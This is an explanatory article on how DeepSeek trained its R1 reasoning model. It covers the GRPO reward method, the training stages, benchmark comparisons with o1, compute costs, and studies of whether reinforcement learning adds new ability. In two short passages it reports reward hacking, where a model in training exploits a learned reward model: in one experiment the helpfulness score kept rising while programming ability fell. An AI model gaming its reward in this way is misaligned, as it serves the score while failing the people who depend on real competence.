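The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward depended only on the result. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The format reward went to answers that placed the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and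 15,000 logic puzzles. There were no mathematical proofs, because a simple program cannot easily check a proof.

No part of the reward measured the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a sound argument. Guo and colleagues decided against training a second neural network to judge the reasoning because, in long training runs, a model tends to find answers that such a judge overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

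### How GRPO works

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. The score is called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary around their mean. For R1-Zero, G was 16.

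Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other results give other scores:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
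|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare mistake therefore has a large effect on the model. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the formula divides zero by zero, which training software treats as zero. The model then gets no signal, even about which wrong answer was closest, so it learns about accuracy only from questions it solves some of the time.

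Reinforcement learning needs a capable base model, partly because a weak one rarely produces right answers to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer only about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem in 15.6% of attempts, which was V3-Base's average on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, the group contains a right answer 93% of the time. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, a commentary from a research group that tracks AI development, also argues that a stronger base model gets useful rewards more often at the start.

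GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all questions and answers:

J = average of { min[ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β D_i }

The ratio ρ_i is the current model's probability of writing answer i divided by that of the older version that wrote it. J rises as the answer becomes more likely if A_i is positive, and as it becomes less likely if A_i is negative. In the example, doubling the probability of a right answer raises its contribution from 1.73 to 3.46.

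The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the minimum ensures that pushing an answer's probability beyond those limits doesn't increase the objective. This prevents one batch of answers from changing the model too much. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers set ε to 10, so an answer could become up to 11 times as likely before the limit applied. They found that a low limit discarded much of the training signal and a high one could make training unstable.

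The last term discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. It is

D_i = x_i − log x_i − 1,

where x_i is the reference copy's probability of writing the answer divided by the current model's. D_i is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The researchers gave this penalty a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore end up far from V3-Base, as long as it did not get there too fast.

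Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual alternative to GRPO, needs a second network called a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) gives two objections to value models. A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also unreliable for long reasoning, because the model being trained may later correct an early mistake.

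In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO with its default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it saves compute and effort, which matters most to a laboratory short of chips.

### What changed during training

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The first version of the paper reported an average of 71.0%, which is the figure Mercer and colleagues cite. Epoch AI counted about 8,000 training steps in that version, so the increase to 77.9% probably reflects the remaining steps and a higher limit on answer length. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the researchers doubled that limit.

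R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, it soon solved at least 90% of the problems in the three easiest levels. Its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early answers, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model learning that re-examining its work is useful. Word counts alone are weak evidence for that, since a model can write "wait" without correcting anything, but the rise in accuracy on hard problems fits their interpretation. It is a separate question whether V3-Base already had these abilities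 and training merely made it use them.

### The stages that turned R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages. The researchers tested the model after each one:

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | Aider (editing code) |
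|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Dev1 | Starter examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| R1-Dev3 | 800,000 supervised samples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

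To create starter examples for training R1, the researchers had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The researchers then trained V3-Base to imitate these solutions, mostly because users prefer reasoning that reads like first-person thought. Guo and colleagues warn that this style reflects their own design choices, is not a sign of human-like intelligence, and may lead users to trust the model too much. Because the set of examples was small, the model remained well behind R1-Zero in mathematics, but the training had raised V3-Base's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 59.0%. This indicates how much a model can gain from a few thousand good solutions once another model has found them.

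The reinforcement learning stage for reasoning used the same method as R1-Zero and regained most of the lost mathematics performance. The researchers added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a small model, this reward stopped the model from mixing languages but slightly lowered its coding scores.

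**Supervised samples.** The researchers had the model from the previous stage answer a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct answers, which produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers had done little for writing, translation or ordinary conversation, so they added about 200,000 samples on other tasks, many from V3's own training data. They then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection. The score on Aider, a test of editing existing code, rose by 19 points. The collection came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly 0.03% of the text used to pre-train V3, so this fine-tuning took very little compute.

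The final stage of training was a second round of reinforcement learning, which lasted 1,700 steps. It combined the rule-based rewards with two reward models, one neural network that scored answers for helpfulness and another that scored them for safety. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 steps because training against them for longer led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 25 points in this stage, while its AIME score barely changed.

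These stages made R1 much more useful, but R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 to 78.8) and on a test of graduate-level science (75.8 to 71.5).

### R1 and o1 in January 2025

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, which scored higher on the AIME than the version OpenAI had announced in September. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they could not easily access o1 from mainland China.

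| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent contest problems | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7 | 53.3 |
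| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The models scored nearly the same in mathematics and programming contests. Their AIME scores differed by the equivalent of less than a tenth of a problem on a 15-problem exam. R1 scored clearly lower on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, and on Aider.

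R1's training probably explains both weaknesses. A model cannot use reasoning to work out an obscure fact it did not learn in pre-training. V3 had scored only 24.9 on SimpleQA, and R1's additional training raised this by about five points. In software engineering, each solution takes a long time to test, so DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

R1 might have done well on the 2024 AIME because V3's pre-training text contained the problems. DeepSeek removed text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but admits that this cannot catch paraphrases. R1 also did well on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release, so its mathematical ability was real. It solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3.

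Epoch AI judged R1 and o1 comparable for most purposes but thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. These scores show that in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek came close to a product OpenAI was selling, but they do not show whether it kept up afterwards.

### What the final training runs cost

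The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the base model, V3, and a later DeepSeek paper covers the reasoning training for R1. Both estimate the cost of training by multiplying the hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
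| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's supervised samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The reasoning training took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000. That total rightly includes R1-Zero, because R1's starter examples came from it. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. A Reuters report published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, mentions only the 80 hours, which account for just over a quarter of the $294,000.

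Training V3 took 19 times as many GPU-hours as the reasoning training, and R1 could not have existed without V3. DeepSeek's researchers tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters but got no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and they succeeded only with larger models. The $294,000 is therefore what it cost DeepSeek to turn a strong base model that it already had into a reasoning model.

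The dollar figures depend on the assumed rental price of the chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for similar chips. At those prices, the total would be between $4.4 million and $8.8 million.

Some American companies and officials doubted DeepSeek's figures, but a simple calculation supports the figure for V3. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training needed

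6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H800 can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At full speed, the training run would have taken about 610,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported more than four times as many, which means its chips ran at about 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI, which made this calculation, concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. The calculation cannot prove what DeepSeek did, but it removes the main reason to doubt the reported number, which was that it seemed impossibly small.

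Epoch AI was less accurate about R1. Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training had taken about $1 million of chip time. It had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each step, and assumed 65,536, but the real number was 512. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI inferred, R1-Zero would have written about 21 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of the 2 trillion in the estimate. Yet R1-Zero cost about a fifth of what Epoch AI had estimated for that stage. Each token must therefore have taken many times more chip time than Epoch AI expected, even if the answers were much longer than 4,000 tokens.

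A likely reason is that reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. The model writes its answers one token at a time, and chips can sit idle while the longest answers finish or while a program tests the answers. DeepSeek's researchers worked hard to reduce these delays. Denain and Wu also assume that chips do much less useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

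### How V3 saved compute

Most of V3's savings come from its mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 parts, called experts, plus one more expert that processes every token. For each token, the network computes how well each of the 256 matches the token and uses the best eight. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, about 5.5%, for any one token. This lets it store a great deal of knowledge with less arithmetic than a conventional network of the same size would need.

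The design works well only if the network spreads tokens fairly evenly across the experts, because otherwise the chips that hold underused experts sit idle. After each training step, DeepSeek's software slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones. Earlier methods added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse.

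A second saving was in memory. To write each token, a language model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for all the tokens before it. V3 stores these in compressed form and reconstructs them when needed. This takes more arithmetic but much less memory, which helps when a model writes long chains of thought. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers are less precise, but they take half the space and chips can process them faster. According to the V3 report, nobody had previously shown that 8-bit training worked for such a large model.

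In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. Epoch AI calculated that, with no special measures, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pre-training. The H800 made the problem worse because its links to neighbouring chips are less than half as fast as the H100's, although it does arithmetic at the same speed. DeepSeek's engineers arranged for chips to send data while they calculated, and kept more of the traffic on the fastest links. This is a good example of the ingenuity under scarcity that the Brookings commentary described. Part of this work only made up for the weaker links, however, and a laboratory with H100s could use the same methods.

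### The comparison with Llama

To show how efficient V3 was, people usually compared it with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released five months earlier. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it, according to *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a Microsoft catalogue page for the Llama models. When V3 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this was 11 times as many as V3 took. Meta also had better chips, H100s, but V3 performed as well as Llama or better on many tests.

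Much of this difference comes from Llama 3.1 405B being a dense model, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. That is 11 times as many as V3 uses, so if the two models trained on similar amounts of text, mixture of experts could explain most of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta chose a dense design over mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". Meta had plenty of chips, so it could use more compute to lower the risk of failure.

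Sanderson and colleagues make the same comparison but do not use it to estimate how much mixture of experts saves. They warn that the two models also differed in their chips and in other methods, so they use a factor of about 7, from an experiment that held the compute per token constant. The comparison also measures DeepSeek against only one American company, which had made an expensive decision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not published the GPU-hours behind their best models, so outsiders could not tell whether V3 was more efficient than those models. Epoch AI's best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency.

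### Did R1 cost $6 million?

The popular figure is about right for the final training runs that produced V3 and R1, which would have cost $5.9 million in rented chip time. DeepSeek spent far more than that to develop R1.

The V3 report says that its total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The account for R1 likewise leaves out preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters, as well as the failed attempts with smaller models. It also omits two approaches that the researchers abandoned: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and searching systematically through possible solutions, as chess programs do with moves. V3's post-training used solutions from an earlier model in the R1 series, but neither account lists the cost of training that model. Both also omit the salaries of more than 100 researchers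 and the pay of the human annotators.

The reported costs also exclude the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, but the reported costs cover only the hours used in the final runs. Renting that cluster for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $36 million. A company that buys its chips must also pay for them up front.

Denain and Wu compared what three AI companies spent on the final training of their released models with what they spent on all compute for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over later periods. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the compute to develop V3 and R1, including the missing research, cost between $26 million and $61 million, excluding salaries. This estimate is rough because it relies on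 data from only three companies, with wide margins of error, and DeepSeek may have worked differently.

Careless comparisons exaggerated the cost difference between R1 and American models. The Reuters report set R1's $294,000 beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman's figure was for an entire model, while DeepSeek's was only for the last stage of training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* includes the $6 million for the base model and still puts the total well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost. Some of that difference is due to timing. If the cost of reaching a given performance falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, matching a $100 million model from 2023 would cost about $6 million two years later.

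R1's low price added to the impression that it had cost little to train. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, so the difference is weak evidence of what either company spent on training.

For export controls, the number of chips matters more than the dollar cost. The final runs needed 2,048 H800s for less than two months and 512 of them for about 12 days. DeepSeek already had 10,000 A100s, and no realistic control could keep every Chinese laboratory from getting as many chips as the final runs used. The research before those runs needs more chips, and a shortage can slow it, but a laboratory that follows others can skip some of that research because it already knows which methods work. DeepSeek published its methods,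 so other laboratories could try them without repeating its failed experiments. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that these attempts had shown that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance.

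## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what a large model already has

DeepSeek spent 19 times as many GPU-hours training V3 as it spent turning V3 into R1. How much chips matter after R1 depends partly on how those two stages are related. If reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason, a laboratory with few chips might start from a modest base model and use reinforcement learning to make up the difference. If it mainly draws out abilities the model gained in pre-training, good results still depend on the earlier stage, which uses far more computing.

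Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability by giving base models many attempts at each problem. If a base model already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, training it to succeed every time makes it much more reliable but does not give it an entirely new ability.

### How repeated attempts change the score

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is

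Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997^1,024) of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a researcher who samples that many answers would probably count the problem as solvable. In a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used in GRPO for R1-Zero, the chance is only about 5%. During training, about 95% of the groups would therefore contain no right answer, and the model would learn nothing from them about how to solve the problem. Training on other problems could also make the rare solution rarer.

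A test's Pass@N is the average over its problems, and this can reverse the ranking of two models. In this invented test of two problems, training triples the score for one attempt and halves the score for 1,024:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 30% | 0.3% | 15% | 98% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

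Most users would prefer the trained model because they want one right answer and have no way to pick it out of 1,024 attempts. Pass@N at large N measures what researchers call a model's coverage, the problems it can solve in at least one of many attempts.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds little ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative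 science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results, although most of these started from models that had already had some post-training.

On the 2024 AIME, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. (The AIME has two papers a year, and researchers often combine them.) The researchers also ran their own training on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on. Coverage fell as training went on:

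| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from their base models and stayed within those models' limits. They suggest this is partly because a language model has far too many possible sentences to explore at random, whereas a program that learns Go from nothing can try any legal move. Pre-training guides the language model towards sensible sentences, which makes rewards possible but also keeps it close to what it could already do. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of GRPO does not explain the finding. Making the trained model's answers more random, to match the base model's variety, recovered only part of the lost coverage.

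A smaller experiment is consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the results of Yue and colleagues unsurprising but thought the training data too narrow for broad conclusions. According to The Decoder, he called training on only two standard sets of mathematics problems "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training". This criticism applies to most of the mathematics models in the comparison, but not to DAPO-32B, which was trained on different data. DAPO-32B scored far above its base model on the AIME when given few attempts, but still fell behind when both were given many.

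### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A high Pass@N can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes 1,024 attempts may reach the right one through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model and had another AI model check each chain of thought several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up with DAPO-32B when only the answer counted, but DAPO-32B stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct.

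They also offer a mathematical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. If p_c is the share of attempts with correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −p_c(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning.

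If correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and incorrect reasoning with probability β, then whenever α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for attempts with correct reasoning and negative for the rest. Suppose that 20% of attempts reason correctly, α is 90%, and β is 10%. The average advantages are then about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more likely, even though no program checks the reasoning itself.

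The proof covers only the problems used in training and does not guarantee improvement on others. It also fails where a bad habit produces right answers more often than sound reasoning does. In their training run, Wen and colleagues found that a substantial share of the answers to easy problems still contained flawed reasoning after nearly all the final answers had become correct.

Their results also vary between benchmarks. The trained model gained little on two easier sets of problems, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and nothing on Minerva. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found less guessing than this argument suggests. They could judge six of the hardest AIME problems that their base model solved, and for five of those the model had produced at least one valid solution. That sample is tiny, and Wen and colleagues relied on an AI checker that makes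 mistakes. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' advantage on the AIME, but they cannot easily explain it in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

### Longer training and harder problems

A 2025 project called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, challenged the conclusion more directly. ProRL reported that longer training expanded what a model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers saw new patterns of reasoning emerge but acknowledged some loss of coverage. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had kept to a single subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models could explore properly.

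The choice of problems seems to matter as well as the length of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence, where it sometimes succeeds. Pre-training often covers ordinary mathematics and programming tests heavily, which could explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain while experiments on unfamiliar artificial tasks found some.

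A model can also get help with problems beyond that edge. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average Pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In a different procedure, the researchers found the problems that each model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average Pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. Reinforcement learning could build on a new method after a teacher had supplied it.

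In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked for new abilities in 20 trained models that other researchers had released, including a second version of ProRL. He divided each model's improvement into three parts: finishing more often before reaching a limit on answer length, being right more often when it finished, and solving problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up as evidence of new ability when Yang sampled more answers or had the solutions read.

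The second ProRL model's entire gain in physics at its training token limit came from finishing more answers within that limit. More generally, starting models could make up much of this kind of gain if they were allowed to write longer answers. On one group of problems, raising the limit from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 raised their score from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the lower limit.

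This is good evidence that published scores can overstate how much training has taught a model. But Yang's starting models had already learned to write long chains of thought, many by imitating stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. He also tested only physics and mathematics, so his results don't rule out larger gains on less familiar tasks.

### How training changes a model's choice of strategy

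Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same training raised coverage on some tasks and lowered it on others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The Gemma model had already been post-trained, so only the Qwen model was strictly a base model. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in several tests, including BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

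| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
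| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, CodeContests | 23.3 | 21.2 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

In five of the six mathematics comparisons, training improved the model's results with one attempt per problem but worsened them with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, where the models rarely succeeded before training, both models covered many more problems afterwards. This fits ProRL's results, which, according to Cheng and colleagues, show the largest gains where coverage starts low. On one BoxNet problem, the Gemma model failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards, although it had trained only on mathematics. Even a 0.3% success rate before training would have given it only about a 5% chance of failing every time, so for practical purposes the trained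 model could do something the original could not.

The AIME changes are much weaker evidence. The Qwen model's coverage fell from 27 problems to 25 on the 2024 exam and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 exam. Three of these four changes depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024, so another round of sampling could easily have reversed them.

The researchers compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training. They collected 16 answers to each question from each version and used an AI model to group the answers by strategy. Two answers counted as different strategies if they relied on different main ideas, such as simplifying an equation and searching through every case. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three strategies, while all 16 of the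 trained model's answers used the same one of those three.

Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search. This does not prove that training created the new routes, because a route that a base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 base model answers would also include some routes missing from the first.

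Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing an answer into two steps, in which the model first selects a strategy z and then carries it out. Its chance of solving a problem is

p = Σ P(z) × P(correct answer | z),

where the sum runs over the strategies that can work for that problem. Reinforcement learning raises P(z) for strategies that succeed on the training problems, and this preference carries over to problems that the model represents in a similar way. It helps when the favoured strategies also work on the new problem, and it hurts when they crowd out the ones that do.

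Suppose a problem has one workable strategy, which the model always carries out correctly. If the base model selects it 0.01% of the time, Pass@1,024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, is about 10%. If training raises that rate to 1%, Pass@1,024 rises to almost 100%. If the base model instead selects the strategy 0.3% of the time and training lowers the rate to 0.003%, Pass@1,024 falls from 95% to 3%. Coverage can therefore grow or shrink without the model gaining or losing a strategy.

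The researchers saw something like the second case when they added programming problems to the training. The base model solved one of the problems 375 times in 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. After training, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow. The same training raised the share of programming problems solved in one attempt from 19.7% to 31.6%.

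This explanation fits the results well, but its mathematics assumes a fixed list of strategies, each of which the base model already has some chance of selecting. It can therefore show that wider coverage does not require new strategies, but it cannot rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes creates them.

Another kind of experiment also suggests that a few token choices matter. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but replaced its next token with the trained version's first choice wherever the two differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised the score to 13.2% by itself.

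The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once the trained model had made certain choices for it. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that makes the base model's likely choices even likelier, but it brought no consistent gain on the AIME, so the trained model's choices were not just the ones the base model was already most likely to make. Reinforcement learning had taught the model which choices to make at a few important points, using skills that mostly came from pre-training.

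### Much larger training runs

Most of these experiments are much smaller than the training runs of leading models. Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million answers in 200 steps, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, which also had 48 times as many parameters as their Qwen model. They trained for 350 steps only when studying how scores grow with compute. Most of the models that Yue, Wen, Yang and their colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer. The results are good evidence about short training on small and medium-sized models, but they cannot establish a limit on what a model could learn from a far larger run.

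Large runs may achieve more, for two reasons. A laboratory with enough chips can take more attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, 95% of groups of 1,024 answers would include a right one to learn from, compared with 5% of groups of 16, but generating the answers would take 64 times as much computing. A long run can also make progress gradually. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate on a hard one from 0.3% to 3%, the share of 16-answer groups with a right answer rises from 5% to 39%, and the model can start to learn from that problem directly. But coverage kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer, so more steps on the same kind of problem may not be enough.

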